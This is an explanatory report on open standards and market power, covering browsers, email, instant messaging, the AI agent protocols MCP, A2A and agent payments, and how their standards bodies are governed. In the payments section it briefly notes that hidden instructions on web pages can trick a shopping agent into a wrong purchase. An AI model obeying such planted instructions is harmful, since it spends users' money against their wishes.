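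### The web

In the early 1990s the World Wide Web competed with Gopher, a system of menus for finding documents on the internet. In early 1993 the University of Minnesota, which had developed Gopher, announced that it would charge some organisations for the server software. On April 30, CERN, the European physics laboratory where Tim Berners-Lee had invented the web, put the web's basic software in the public domain. Anyone could now build a browser or run a website without paying or asking permission, and many developers left Gopher for the web.

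In 1994 Berners-Lee founded the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) to keep the web's technical languages the same for everyone. The W3C publishes specifications, but it can't force browser makers to follow them. Netscape added its own features to Navigator, then the leading browser, and Microsoft added its own to Internet Explorer. Microsoft's ActiveX let web pages run Windows software, so pages that relied on it did not work properly in other browsers. South Korean banks used ActiveX for many years, so their customers had to keep using Internet Explorer.

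Private extensions were not always harmful. Microsoft also invented a way for a page to fetch new data without reloading. Other browsers copied it, Google built Gmail and Google Maps on it, and the W3C later standardised it.

Microsoft beat Netscape mainly through distribution. It barred computer makers from removing Internet Explorer from Windows, and gave the internet provider AOL a place on the Windows desktop in return for promoting Internet Explorer and supplying other browsers to no more than 15% of its subscribers. The US government sued in 1998. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, but overturned an order to break up the company. The court also ruled that Microsoft could lawfully make an incompatible version of Java, a programming language meant to work on any computer, but could not deceive developers into believing that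 programs written with its tools would run on other systems.

Netscape had lost to Internet Explorer by the early 2000s, when Internet Explorer had about 95% of browser use. Microsoft released no major new version of it between 2001 and 2006. The web's open standards did not prevent this near-monopoly, because people who already had Internet Explorer had little reason to download another browser that showed the same pages.

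The standards did make it easier to end that monopoly. Firefox, the open-source successor to Navigator, could display most websites when it came out in 2004, and by 2009 it had almost a third of browser use. Google released Chrome in 2008 and overtook Internet Explorer in 2012. Both browsers won users while Windows ran on most personal computers, which suggests that browser makers didn't need to control the operating system to compete. The antitrust settlement probably helped too, since it stopped Microsoft from punishing computer makers that installed rival browsers.

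Chrome then became dominant, with roughly 70% of browser use in 2025 by Statcounter's count. Its influence extends beyond its own users because other companies build browsers on its engine, the software that turns a page's code into what the user sees. Opera gave up its own engine in 2013, and Microsoft moved its Edge browser to Google's in 2020. An engine must support thousands of features and keep up with new security threats, and few companies want to pay for that when Google gives its engine away. Only two other major engines remain. Apple makes one and long required every iPhone browser to use it, so a company's restriction on its own platform has helped to limit Google's dominance on the open web. Mozilla makes the other for Firefox, but it gets most of its income from Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine.

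A company that controls the engine can change what other browsers can do. In 2024 and 2025 Google removed the older type of browser extension from Chrome, including versions of popular ad blockers. It cited security and performance, but it also earns most of its money from advertising. Other companies that use Google's engine can keep the old extensions working, but they have to maintain that code themselves.

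Since 2024 the EU's Digital Markets Act has required Google and Apple to show users a screen listing several browsers. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) notes that alternative browsers have reported a surge in use. But several of these, including Opera, Brave and Vivaldi, use Google's engine on Android, which limits what a choice of browsers can achieve. Someone who switches from Chrome to one of them still relies on Google's technology.

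### Email

Email's basic protocol dates from 1982. Anyone can run a mail server, and its users can write to people on every other server. In the compatibility model, this is the case θ = 1, where a large network has no advantage from its size. This helped Google when it launched Gmail in 2004. Microsoft's Hotmail was far larger, but Gmail's users could write to Hotmail's from the start, and Google attracted people by offering 500 times as much free storage.

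Gmail is now the largest email service. Google put its users at 3 billion in January 2026, and the research firm Radicati estimates that about 4.5 billion people use email, so perhaps two thirds of them have a Gmail account, though many also have others. Among mail apps, Litmus, which tracks opened marketing emails, credited Apple's with roughly half of openings in 2025 and Gmail's with a little over a quarter. Apple's share is inflated because its apps can load a message's images automatically, which Litmus may count as an opening. Many people also read Gmail accounts in Apple's app, so Google can have a large share of accounts while Apple has a large share of app use.

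Organisations have also moved their email to large providers. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (2021), by Enze Liu and colleagues, traced which companies handled mail for large samples of internet domains and found that a handful, led by Google and Microsoft, had a dominant and growing role.

Spam explains much of this. The email protocol lets any server send a message to any other, but the receiving server decides whether to put it in the inbox, mark it as spam or refuse it. A provider with billions of messages to learn from can recognise spam more easily, and its decisions affect everyone who sends mail. Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required anyone who sends them more than 5,000 messages a day to prove which domain the messages come from and to offer an easy way to unsubscribe. Google also tells these senders to keep spam complaints below 0.3% of messages. Microsoft introduced similar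 rules for Outlook in 2025.

These rules have benefits. The authentication methods are open standards, and Google reported that unauthenticated messages sent to Gmail users fell by 65%. But small operators have little recourse if a large provider rejects their mail. Carlos Fenollosa, a Spanish engineer, ran his own email server for 23 years and gave up in 2022 because the big providers kept rejecting his messages or hiding them as spam. Other people still run their own servers, but his case shows that a mail service can follow every technical standard and still not reach its users' recipients.

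Email has stayed more competitive than messaging in one important respect. People who own a domain name can switch providers and keep their address, much as telephone customers can keep their numbers. Proton, a Swiss company that sells encrypted email, started in 2014 and had 100 million accounts by 2023. But a Gmail address is on Google's domain, so its user can't take it to another provider.

### AOL and the instant messengers

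Instant messaging had no common standard when it became popular in the late 1990s. AOL owned the two main services, AIM and ICQ, and blocked other companies' users from chatting with its own, citing security, according to Computerworld's *Competitors say instant messaging decision little help*. When AOL merged with the media company Time Warner in January 2001, the FCC could intervene because it had to approve the transfer of licences. Its chairman, William Kennard, compared AOL's directory of users to the telephone numbers that everyone needs to make calls (IT World Canada's *FCC focuses on instant messaging in merger approval*).

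But the FCC did not order AOL to open its existing service. Its condition barred the merged company from offering video messaging over its own broadband lines until it did one of three things:

- adopt a connection standard from a recognised standards body;
- sign a contract to connect with one significant competitor, followed by two more within 180 days;
- show that the condition no longer served the public.

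AOL could therefore keep blocking text messages as long as it did without video. IMUnified, a coalition of AOL's rivals, complained that people already using instant messaging would not benefit in the near term (Next TV's *AOL-Time Warner Deal Closes*).

iTnews' *AOL asks FCC to remove IM restriction* reported that AOL had made no progress on connecting its instant messaging service with competitors' services and had fallen behind them in features, since Microsoft and Yahoo had both introduced video. In 2003 AOL asked the FCC to lift the restriction on its messaging service. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2003) granted the request, mainly because AOL's share of users had fallen even though the services were still not connected.

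| | AOL's share of users |
|---|---|
| June 1999 | 100% |
| March 2000 | 75.3% |
| December 2000 | 61.5% |
| February 2003 | 58.5% |

The FCC reasoned that if the market were tipping, the leader's share, or at least its number of users, should have grown along with the market. But AOL, the leader, lost about 2% of its users between October 2002 and February 2003, while Microsoft's users increased by 10% and Yahoo's by 4%. The February 2003 shares give an HHI of about 4,280, close to the figure for web visits to AI assistants in October 2026.

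A fifth of AOL's users also had another messenger, almost the same proportion as had two telephones in Louisville in 1902. BellSouth, a telephone company, argued that people needed a second service because AOL would not connect to its rivals, so the rivals' shares exaggerated their strength. The FCC replied that people who used several services were not locked in. Both points are plausible. Using two messengers was a nuisance, but it was free and let Microsoft and Yahoo grow without connecting to AOL.

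Two of the five commissioners dissented. In *Statement of Commissioners Michael J. Copps and Jonathan S. Adelstein, Dissenting*, they objected that AOL still had more users than all its competitors combined and that its share had fallen only slightly in more than two years. They thought the FCC had hardly considered how lifting the condition would affect future connections.

Later events gave each side some support. Microsoft and Yahoo connected their messengers in 2006, as theory predicts for firms trying to catch up with a leader. AOL lost its lead anyway as people moved to social networks and mobile phones, and it closed AIM in 2017. So interoperability wasn't necessary to displace AOL. But much of AOL's decline was due to a new kind of device, and the mobile messengers that took over were also closed.

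### Google Talk and XMPP

Messaging had an open alternative, XMPP. Programmers created it in 1999 under the name Jabber, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains many of the internet's standards, published the protocol as XMPP in 2004. It works much like email, with many independent servers that pass messages to one another. Google adopted XMPP for Google Talk in 2005 and opened its servers to others in early 2006, which let people on small Jabber servers chat with Gmail users.

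In 2013 Google began to replace Google Talk with Hangouts, which did not connect to outside servers. Google complained that other large companies had not opened their networks in return. Microsoft, for instance, had let Outlook users chat with people on Google Talk without giving Google's users equal access to Microsoft's network. Spam from outside servers was another problem.

In *How to Kill a Decentralised Network* (2023), Lionel Dricot, who had contributed to XMPP software, blames Google for XMPP's decline. He recalls that Google's servers did not follow the protocol closely, so volunteers spent their time working around Google's faults. When Google left, its users hardly noticed because most of their contacts also used Google, but people on small servers suddenly lost most of their contacts. As in the compatibility model, the smaller network's users lost more because they had gained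 more from the connection.

XMPP might have remained niche without Google, since few people used it before 2005, and Google's withdrawal took away nothing that XMPP's supporters had built themselves. The protocol is still in use. WhatsApp built its service on a modified version of it but never connected to outside servers, which shows that a company can use an open standard inside a closed network.

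### WhatsApp's duty to connect

Article 7 of the DMA goes further than the FCC did, because it applies to a dominant messenger's existing service. Meta's WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger must exchange messages with any messaging service in the EU that makes a reasonable request. Meta can't charge for this and has three months to make the connection work. The European Commission's *Messaging Interoperability* sets out three stages for WhatsApp: text and files between two people by March 2024, group chats by September 2025, and voice and video calls by September 2027.

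Meta publishes the technical terms. A rival's users normally connect straight to WhatsApp's server, though the rival may place its own server in between if it accepts extra security requirements. Messages must be end-to-end encrypted so that the companies carrying them can't read them. Meta (2026) argues that direct connections help it spot spam and abusive accounts, and warns that it can't control what another app does with a message after delivery. Those concerns are reasonable, but unlike email, this design sends every message through Meta's system, and connecting two small messengers to WhatsApp doesn't connect them to each other.

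Few companies have connected their apps to WhatsApp. It began connecting with BirdyChat, a Latvian work app, and Haiket, a voice-messaging app, in November 2025, but Haiket was still testing its connection in March 2026. Meta opened group chats to other apps on December 4, 2026, more than a year after the deadline, because it was waiting for its partners to be ready. BirdyChat, now called Balsio, is the only app that supports them (Stan, *WhatsApp users in Europe can now join group chats from another app*, 2026). Balsio limits each mixed group to 20 people (GeekRadar, *WhatsApp opens group chats to Balsio in Europe. Here's what members share*, 2026).

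Neither partner is a major rival. According to a European Commission staff paper, several established messaging services have asked about connecting but have not done so. Signal and Threema, which compete on privacy, said in 2024 that they would not connect because doing so would weaken the protection they offer.

Nobody has published how many people send messages between the apps. When BirdyChat opened to everyone in May 2026, it had a waiting list of 50,000 and expected about 40 million WhatsApp users to see a notice about it in their settings (PPC Land's *BirdyChat opens to 50k waitlist with WhatsApp interoperability in Europe* (2026)). Even if everyone on the list had joined, BirdyChat would have had one user for every 800 people expected to see the notice.

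Meta also leaves the connection off until a WhatsApp user turns it on. Galaxus' *Opening up WhatsApp like this achieves nothing* complains that a BirdyChat user must therefore persuade each contact to search through WhatsApp's settings first. This matters most for group chats, since every WhatsApp member has to have turned the feature on. If people decide independently, the chance that a whole group can take part falls quickly as the group grows:

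| WhatsApp users who have turned it on | One contact can take part | All of 5 contacts can | All of 10 contacts can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 60% |

Friends and colleagues may turn the feature on together, which would improve these odds. But even with a legal right to connect, the practical degree of compatibility, θ, can be close to zero if the dominant firm's users have to turn the feature on first. Turning it on for everyone would help, but would also expose people to messages from apps they know nothing about.

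The European Commission's staff think it is too soon to judge Article 7, and a year with one or two tiny partners is a weak test. The Commission has also declined to extend the duty to social networks for now. A study it commissioned found that connecting social networks would be technically harder and that users and businesses had limited interest in it. Demand may be low partly because a second messenger is free, so people who dislike WhatsApp can install Signal and keep WhatsApp for everyone else.

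### Where power went, and what stayed open

In each of the open systems, firms gained power over something the standard did not cover. Web standards described how a page should look, but not which browser came with a computer or which search engine came with the browser. In 2024 a US federal judge found that Google handled about 90% of American searches and had illegally protected that position by paying to be the default. The email protocol left each provider to decide which messages to trust, and nothing in the XMPP messaging standard required Google to stay connected to other services. Android has followed a similar course, with closed Google services running on top of open code.

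When anyone can supply a browser or a mail server, competition pushes its price toward zero, so companies look for profit in something rivals can't easily copy, such as being the default choice, a huge engineering budget or data about spam. An open standard may then make those advantages more valuable. Google gained from free browsers and free websites because they gave people more reasons to search.

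Even so, the open layer produced new companies on a scale that closed networks did not. Google's founders did not need Microsoft's permission to put a search engine on the web in 1998, although Microsoft would soon control nearly every browser. Of the seven firms the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, four (Alphabet, Amazon, Booking and Meta) started as websites. This is good evidence that open standards let newcomers grow but don't keep them from becoming dominant.

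Openness also limited what dominant firms could charge. Microsoft never made online shops pay to reach Internet Explorer's users, even when the browser had 95% of use. Apple, by contrast, controls which apps people can install on most iPhones, and for years it took up to 30% of what they spent on digital goods inside those apps. Open standards were not the only reason for Microsoft's restraint, since it was under antitrust supervision, but shops were hard to charge when they could reach customers through any browser. Google collects large sums from businesses that want a prominent place in its search results, but a shop pays Google nothing when a customer types in the shop's address.

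The timing of a standard also seems to matter. Email and the web had open rules before any company dominated them, so firms that joined later had to accept those rules to reach anyone. The FCC and the Commission tried to open messengers that already had most of the users, and AOL and Meta had little reason to make connecting with rival services attractive. AI assistants are closer to the early web and email, since no firm dominates the market. But they may weaken the protection that the web gave to shops and publishers. A person who asks an assistant for running shoes may never see a shop's address, so the assistant's choice could decide whether the shop gets a visitor, even if every website remains open.

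## How do open protocols connect AI agents, and what do they leave closed?

Open protocols let any assistant use any service that supports them, and each side builds its connection only once. But services can choose not to take part, and the company behind the assistant still controls the user's history and decides which services the assistant uses. The best established of them, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects assistants to tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to one another, and several newer protocols handle payments.

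### How an assistant uses a service through MCP

Anthropic published MCP in November 2024. The current version dates from July 28, 2026, and Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) sets the next release for March 30, 2027.

Suppose United changed its mind and let outside assistants rebook its passengers. The official Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation would call the traveller's assistant the "host". United would run a "server", a program that offers functions to assistants. A "client" inside the host would connect to United's server. The host creates a separate client for each server, so it would have another for her calendar. A server can also run on the user's own computer, for example to let an assistant read her files.

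Changing her flight would take four steps:

1. The client asks United's server which versions and features of MCP it supports. Every connection used to start with an exchange of this kind. Since July 2026 each request has carried the necessary details itself, so the client can skip this step and any of United's computers can answer.
2. The client asks for a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs the tool needs. The host combines the lists from all its servers and gives them to the AI model.
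3. The model compares the traveller's request with the list, chooses the tool for changing flights and fills in the inputs. The client sends the call to United.
4. United's server makes the change and returns the result. The host passes it to the model, which tells the traveller.

Without the version numbers and other housekeeping, the call might look like this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
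  "params": {
    "name": "change_flight",
    "arguments": {
      "ticket": "AB1234",
      "new_date": "2026-12-10",
      "max_extra_fare": 150
    }
  }
}
```

United's server might reply:

```json
{
  "result": {
    "content": [
      {"type": "text", "text": "Moved to December 10, 10:25. Extra fare: $90."}
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

Real exchanges can take more turns. If two Thursday flights fit, the server can ask which one she prefers, and the client repeats the call with her answer. If the model enters a date in the past, the server can explain the error so the model can try again. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call.

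MCP standardizes the format of these messages but not what a flight change must contain. Another airline could call its tool "modify_booking" and require different inputs, and the model would adapt by reading the tool's description. Airlines therefore don't have to agree on a rebooking format, which has probably helped MCP spread.

### Fewer connections, but not fewer permissions

Suppose there are 5 assistants and 100 services. Without a common protocol, connecting every assistant to every service takes 5 × 100 = 500 custom connections. With a common protocol, each assistant and each service implements it once, for a total of 5 + 100 = 105 implementations.

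| | Custom connections | Common protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 5 assistants and 100 services | 500 | 105 |
| Added by a sixth assistant | 100 | 1 |
| Added by another service, with 5 assistants | 5 | 1 |

The saving matters most for a new assistant. If each connection costs $5,000, connecting to all 100 services costs $500,000 without the protocol and $5,000 with it. The new assistant can also use any MCP server that a service built for the leading assistant's users, if the service grants it access.

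A service can still decide which assistants to admit, so the 105 implementations may need as many as 500 permissions. Logging in is also harder to standardise than calling a tool. The July 2026 release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges that developers spend most of their integration time on authorization. The new version should reduce this work by moving toward a document that each assistant's maker publishes once, instead of having the assistant register separately with every service.

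Use of MCP has grown very quickly. By July 2026, its main software kits had almost half a billion downloads a month, and the two most popular kits had each passed a billion in total. These figures include automatic downloads by build systems, so they show that many developers depend on MCP but not how many people use it. A more direct measure comes from Honeycomb, a software monitoring company, where agents now make nearly 20% of interactive queries each month.

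### How agents find and instruct each other

MCP treats United's server as a set of tools. A2A connects an agent to another agent, which can plan its own work and ask questions. Google published A2A in April 2025 because its customers were using agents from several suppliers, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). IBM merged its competing protocol into A2A that August. A2A and MCP now both belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body.

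The traveller's assistant could use A2A to arrange a new meeting time with a colleague's assistant. This example follows the steps in *A2A v1.0*, a developer guide (Ghumare, 2026). The colleague's assistant has an "agent card", a file at a standard web address that lists its skills and how to reach it and log in. The traveller's assistant reads the card and sends a message asking for half an hour on Thursday. The other assistant can answer at once or open a task with its own ID number.

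The task then moves through defined states, such as "working", "input required" and "completed". The traveller's assistant can ask for updates, keep a connection open to receive them, or have the other assistant notify it. When the task is completed, the traveller's assistant receives the result, perhaps a calendar invitation. Neither assistant has access to the other's model, memory, tools or plans, so the colleague's assistant could use MCP to check a calendar without revealing the rest of the calendar.

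The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations supported A2A in April 2026, and A2A's backers still gave that figure in August. Declaring support takes little effort, so deployments are better evidence. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei uses A2A to connect Celia, the assistant built into its phones, with agents inside other companies' apps. WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, is connecting to assistants from Huawei and other phone makers so that people can ask them to send messages or start calls. This shows that A2A can link an assistant to a very large app when the app's owner agrees.

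### How agents pay

An assistant that buys a flight needs a way to prove that its user agreed to pay. Four major payment protocols (AP2, ACP, x402 and MPP) appeared within about a year, according to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026).

Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard and PayPal. Fireblocks, which sells software for digital assets, explains that AP2 records each purchase in three digitally signed "mandates". For the traveller, the first would record her request to move to Thursday for no more than $150, the second the flight that the assistant found, and the third the $90 charge. If she disputed the charge, her bank could compare it with what she had asked for. Google has since given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login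 standards. It has also added support for purchases that an agent makes while the user is away, under instructions the user approved in advance.

The x402 protocol lets an agent pay through an ordinary web request. A website answers the request with a price, and the agent pays and repeats the request. This could suit an agent that needs a single article or one answer from a database. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, contributed the protocol to a foundation that the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in July with 40 members. Fireblocks cites a count of over 100 million x402 transactions on one payment network, Base, by the end of March 2026. Most of the value, however, was in larger payments, not the tiny ones that x402 makes possible.

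The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) covers online shopping through an agent. Valentin's *The Agent Economy* argues that ACP, AP2 and x402 mostly complement one another, but Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) describes x402 as one of at least two standards competing to handle payments between machines. If three rival payment standards survived and everyone supported all of them, the 5 assistants and 100 services would need 315 implementations, still fewer than 500. But a small shop might support only one, and could then sell only through assistants that also supported it.

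Valentin also points out that a correctly signed mandate may not match what the user wanted. Hidden instructions on a web page can trick an agent into choosing the wrong purchase before anyone signs the mandate. Payment protocols can help settle who authorised a purchase, but they can't make the agent choose well.

### What services can withhold

United could follow every rule of MCP and still prevent assistants from changing flights. The specification allows a server to list no tools, or to vary the list with the caller's permissions. United could therefore show flight times to every assistant and offer the tool for changing flights only to a partner that paid for it.

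*Open Protocols Can Prevent AI Monopolies* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) describes two ways a service can limit MCP through its API (application programming interface), which other companies' software uses to connect to the service. It can close the API or make it worse, as Reddit and Twitter did when they put theirs behind paywalls. It can also limit a competitor's access. Salesforce (which owns Slack), Atlassian and Notion have limited access by Glean, whose software draws on data from many workplace apps, while launching competing products.

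A service can also open its API but leave out the most useful data. Meta personalises its own assistant with a person's history on Facebook and Instagram, but does not offer other companies the full profile. An outside assistant may be able to read someone's posts but not what Meta has inferred from years of their behaviour.

A few services may have most of this power. *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again* (2025), an article from the Social Science Research Council, states that MCP relies heavily on a few services, though it gives no figures. This is plausible because many people keep most of their work in a handful of large services. If so, the number of servers is a poor measure of openness. Moure and colleagues counted well over 5,000 servers in July 2025, but if ten of them handled most requests, the owners of those ten could close off most of what people use MCP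 for.

### What the assistant's owner controls

MCP keeps the full conversation with the host and sends each server only the information it needs. This protects privacy, because United would receive a ticket number and a date without learning why the meeting had moved. But only the company behind the assistant can combine data on its user's activity across her airline, calendar and bank. A user could keep the assistant's memory of her on her own MCP server, but assistant companies don't have to support that.

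The same company also influences which service gets each request. If two travel agencies offer a tool for finding flights, MCP has no rule for choosing between them. The model picks one, and the assistant's maker can train or instruct it to prefer a partner's tool. Services will also compete to be picked. Ghumare advises developers to treat the example requests in an A2A agent card more like advertising copy than documentation, because other agents use them to choose where to send work.

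This influence grows with the number of tools. A model can't easily consider thousands of tool descriptions at once, so some assistants search for relevant tools first. The search works much like a search engine's ranking, and the model can't choose a service that the search leaves out. In late 2025 Anthropic added this kind of search to its own developer software rather than to MCP, and that could make its client work better than others.

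Much the same is true of what the user sees. A seat map is hard to describe in text, so an optional extension called MCP Apps lets a service supply its own screen. The assistant displays it in a sealed-off frame, according to *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification*. OpenAI had first built its own system for putting other companies' apps inside ChatGPT, with poorly documented features that it did not intend for other assistants. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and an open-source project then proposed a shared version, which became an MCP extension, much as Microsoft's early additions to the web became common features. But an assistant's maker can still choose not to support the extension, or to show the traveller a line of text where United would have shown her its paid extras.

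### Agents on the provider's servers

Developers used to run agents on their own computers. The developer's program sent a request to OpenAI's model, received an instruction to use a tool, ran the tool and sent the result back. Developers could switch to another company's model without changing much of the program. But the program had to send the whole conversation to OpenAI again for each tool call, which became slow as agents used more tools.

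In March 2025 OpenAI released its Responses API, which runs the agent loop on OpenAI's own servers. Google later launched a similar service, the Interactions API, and Anthropic also began running some tools and managing agents' data on its servers. These hosted agents can use outside MCP servers, but each call must travel from the provider to the outside server and back. The provider's own web search or file search can run much closer to the model. *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again* warns that developers may choose the provider's tools because they respond faster, and then find it hard to leave.

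The article gives no measurements, and the delay alone may not be decisive. If an agent makes 30 tool calls, the model needs 2 seconds before each one, and an outside server adds 0.3 seconds to each call, the task takes 69 seconds instead of 60. Many users would accept that for a better tool, but if the tools were equally good, a developer would have little reason to choose the slower one.

The agent itself may be harder to move than its tools. A developer who lets OpenAI store an agent's data and manage its work has to rebuild that part to switch to Google, even if every outside tool uses MCP. Providers could remedy this by letting developers run their own MCP servers in the provider's cloud, beside the agent, but none of the major providers' hosted agents allowed this in December 2025. Developers can also avoid the problem by keeping the agent on their own machines. The AI researcher Andrej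 Karpathy thinks this helped Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, because it could work directly with a user's own files and settings.

### Can open protocols prevent an AI monopoly?

Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss argue that as models become interchangeable, AI companies compete more on "context", meaning a user's conversations, files and habits. An assistant with more context gives better answers, attracts more users and collects still more context. MCP should weaken this cycle, because any assistant can use it to reach data that people keep in other services.

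If the traveller changed assistants, her new one could use MCP to read her calendar on the first day and, if United allowed it, her booking. It would not know the preferences her old assistant had learned. MCP therefore makes switching easier when the data she needs is in other companies' services, but not when it is in the old assistant's memory.

MCP could even strengthen the cycle. Every service the traveller connects gives her assistant more to learn from, and the most popular assistant learns from the most people. Moure and colleagues acknowledge that MCP may be increasing use of the large developers' chatbots by giving those chatbots more tools.

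Their argument is also more cautious than their title. They accept that MCP can reach only what a service's API exposes, and that the web and email markets became concentrated despite open protocols. They describe how Anthropic, which created MCP, temporarily cut off direct access to its Claude models for Windsurf, a coding app, when OpenAI was about to buy it. MCP could not prevent this because it connects an app to tools but does not give it a right to use a model.

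Events since July 2025 give the claim only limited support. Moure and colleagues cited Perplexity as a sign that independent apps could succeed with other companies' models, but its web traffic has since fallen sharply. Gemini and Claude gained on ChatGPT as MCP spread, but MCP can't explain their gains because all three support it. It may still have kept ChatGPT from securing exclusive connections to popular services.

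Moure and colleagues propose three measures to make open protocols more effective:

- Major platforms would have to give accredited developers free access to a user's data if she agreed. The duty would start with the EU's designated gatekeepers and the major AI providers.
- Users could take an assistant's memory to other apps, under common security standards.
- Rules would limit what AI companies can do with personal data. For example, a company could use the fact that someone is vegetarian to suggest restaurants, but could not use intimate conversations to target advertisements. Users could also correct or delete their profiles.

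The duty to give access would do the most to fix MCP's main weakness, because it would stop the largest platforms from withholding data. It is modelled on the EU's open-banking law, which requires banks to share account data with licensed companies. Bank records are fairly uniform, but an assistant's context includes conversations, code and guesses about what someone likes, and regulators would have to decide which of these belong to the user. Accreditation would also cost a start-up proportionally more than it would cost Google or OpenAI, and those two could use the scheme to collect each other's data unless the rules excluded them.

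Moure and colleagues write that software architecture shapes markets more immediately than policy does, but this measure depends on a legal duty. It also would not initially cover airlines such as United.

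## Who writes the standards, and can a dominant firm capture them?

Eight large companies hold most of the power in the foundation that houses the main agent protocols, and Anthropic employees still make the final decisions on MCP. Anthropic's power is limited because OpenAI and Google could stop supporting MCP if Anthropic used it against them. A dominant firm is more likely to leave a standard open and tie it to products that rivals can't copy, as Google did with Android.

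### The Agentic AI Foundation

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that manages many open-source projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) in December 2025. Its first projects were Anthropic's MCP; goose, an agent from the payments company Block; and OpenAI's AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents (Linux Foundation, 2025). By October 2026 the AAIF had 10 projects (Deutscher, 2026). The foundation reported 305 members (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

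A member's influence depends on what it pays. The Agentic AI Foundation charges companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation the following dues, and others up to $20,000 more:

| Level | Dues | Formal influence |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (limit of 8) | $350,000 | A guaranteed board seat each |
| Gold | $200,000 | May stand for board seats that Gold members share |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | May nominate people to committees |
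| Associate (non-profits, universities, governments) | Free | No vote |

The Platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The dues are tiny for companies that spend billions on AI, so the limit of eight Platinum places matters more. All are taken, so Apple and Meta could not buy one now.

The board controls the budget and approves new projects. Each Platinum member also appoints one person to the Technical Committee, which reviews projects that want to join (Nalley, 2026, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*). Nalley chairs the board and works for Amazon. Any member can join the working groups, but at first only Platinum and Gold members chaired them. Pineda (2026) admits in *A Stronger Voice*, an article on the AAIF's own site, that members with useful experience often couldn't see how to contribute it.

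When the AAIF launched, a participant on a W3C mailing list called it a "pay for access model". Cornejo replied in the same discussion (*Agentic AI Foundation*) that the W3C charges fees too and that such fees mostly pay for staff. That is a fair point, but the AAIF sells guaranteed board seats, while the W3C's members elect its main technical and advisory groups.

### Who can change MCP

The AAIF's board does not write MCP. When Anthropic donated the protocol, Model Context Protocol (2025) announced that each project would control its own technical direction and that the same people would keep making decisions about MCP.

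Suppose an engineer at a small travel company wants MCP to require assistants to tell users when a service has paid to be chosen. Under the Model Context Protocol rules, her idea would go through three steps:

1. She submits a Specification Enhancement Proposal, a written case for changing the protocol, and other people comment on it.
2. The Core Maintainers, who steer the specification and meet every two weeks, vote on it.
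3. The Lead Maintainers can veto the result, though the rules expect them to explain their reasons in public.

The two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, both work for Anthropic. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced Delimarsky's promotion in April 2026, when an Amazon engineer also joined the Core Maintainers. The Lead Maintainers appoint and remove the Core Maintainers and have the sole right to propose changes to the rules. A change then needs approval from the Linux Foundation's legal entity and two thirds of the Core Maintainers. There are eight Core Maintainers, including the two leads, so a change needs six votes. At least three of the eight work for Anthropic and could block a change by voting together.

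The project gives seats to individuals instead of companies, partly to prevent capture by any one organisation. A maintainer who left Anthropic for Google would keep their seat. The rule offers only modest protection, since people rarely vote against their employer's important interests.

Still, Anthropic has a strong reason to be fair, because MCP is of little use to anyone if rival assistants abandon it. Anthropic's engineers worked with OpenAI's on the MCP Apps extension, for instance. Nalley says the AAIF's neutral governance made this possible, but the companies published their proposal for the extension in November 2025, before the AAIF existed.

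### Four older institutions

Other bodies also write standards for agents, under quite different rules.

| | Who takes part, and at what cost | How it decides | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP at the AAIF | Anyone can contribute free; maintainers decide | Maintainers vote, leads can veto | Contributors license theirs free under Apache 2.0 |
| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | Anyone; attending in person costs several hundred dollars | Rough consensus | Participants disclose patents they know of, but may charge |
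| World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) | About 350 member organisations; large firms pay tens of thousands of dollars a year | Consensus, then review by members | Working-group participants license essential patents free |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | A US agency; free for the public to comment | The agency decides | Guidance is free to use, but gives no rights to companies' patents |
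| ISO/IEC, two international bodies that set AI standards jointly | National standards bodies; companies join through these, at fees that vary | One vote per country; a draft needs two thirds in favour and no more than a quarter against | Owners may charge on reasonable terms |

The IETF works by rough consensus, so a majority is not enough. The chairs must judge whether the group has dealt with serious objections. At a meeting in Vienna in July 2026, engineers from companies including Huawei, Nokia, Cisco and Alibaba wanted a working group on communication between agents. One of their examples was a traveller who tells her assistant to cancel the hotel but keep the flight. Every agent involved in the trip has to receive that instruction. The IETF's draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) record that participants favoured forming a group by 154 to 51 but rejected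 its proposed scope by 124 to 38. Neither count was binding, and the chairs sent the question back to a mailing list.

At the same meeting, 137 people were willing to write or review documents, but only 42 were willing to implement the result. One participant asked why developers who already use MCP and A2A would rebuild their systems on a new IETF layer. The IETF can't force them to, so a large majority in Vienna may matter less than a decision by two or three assistant companies.

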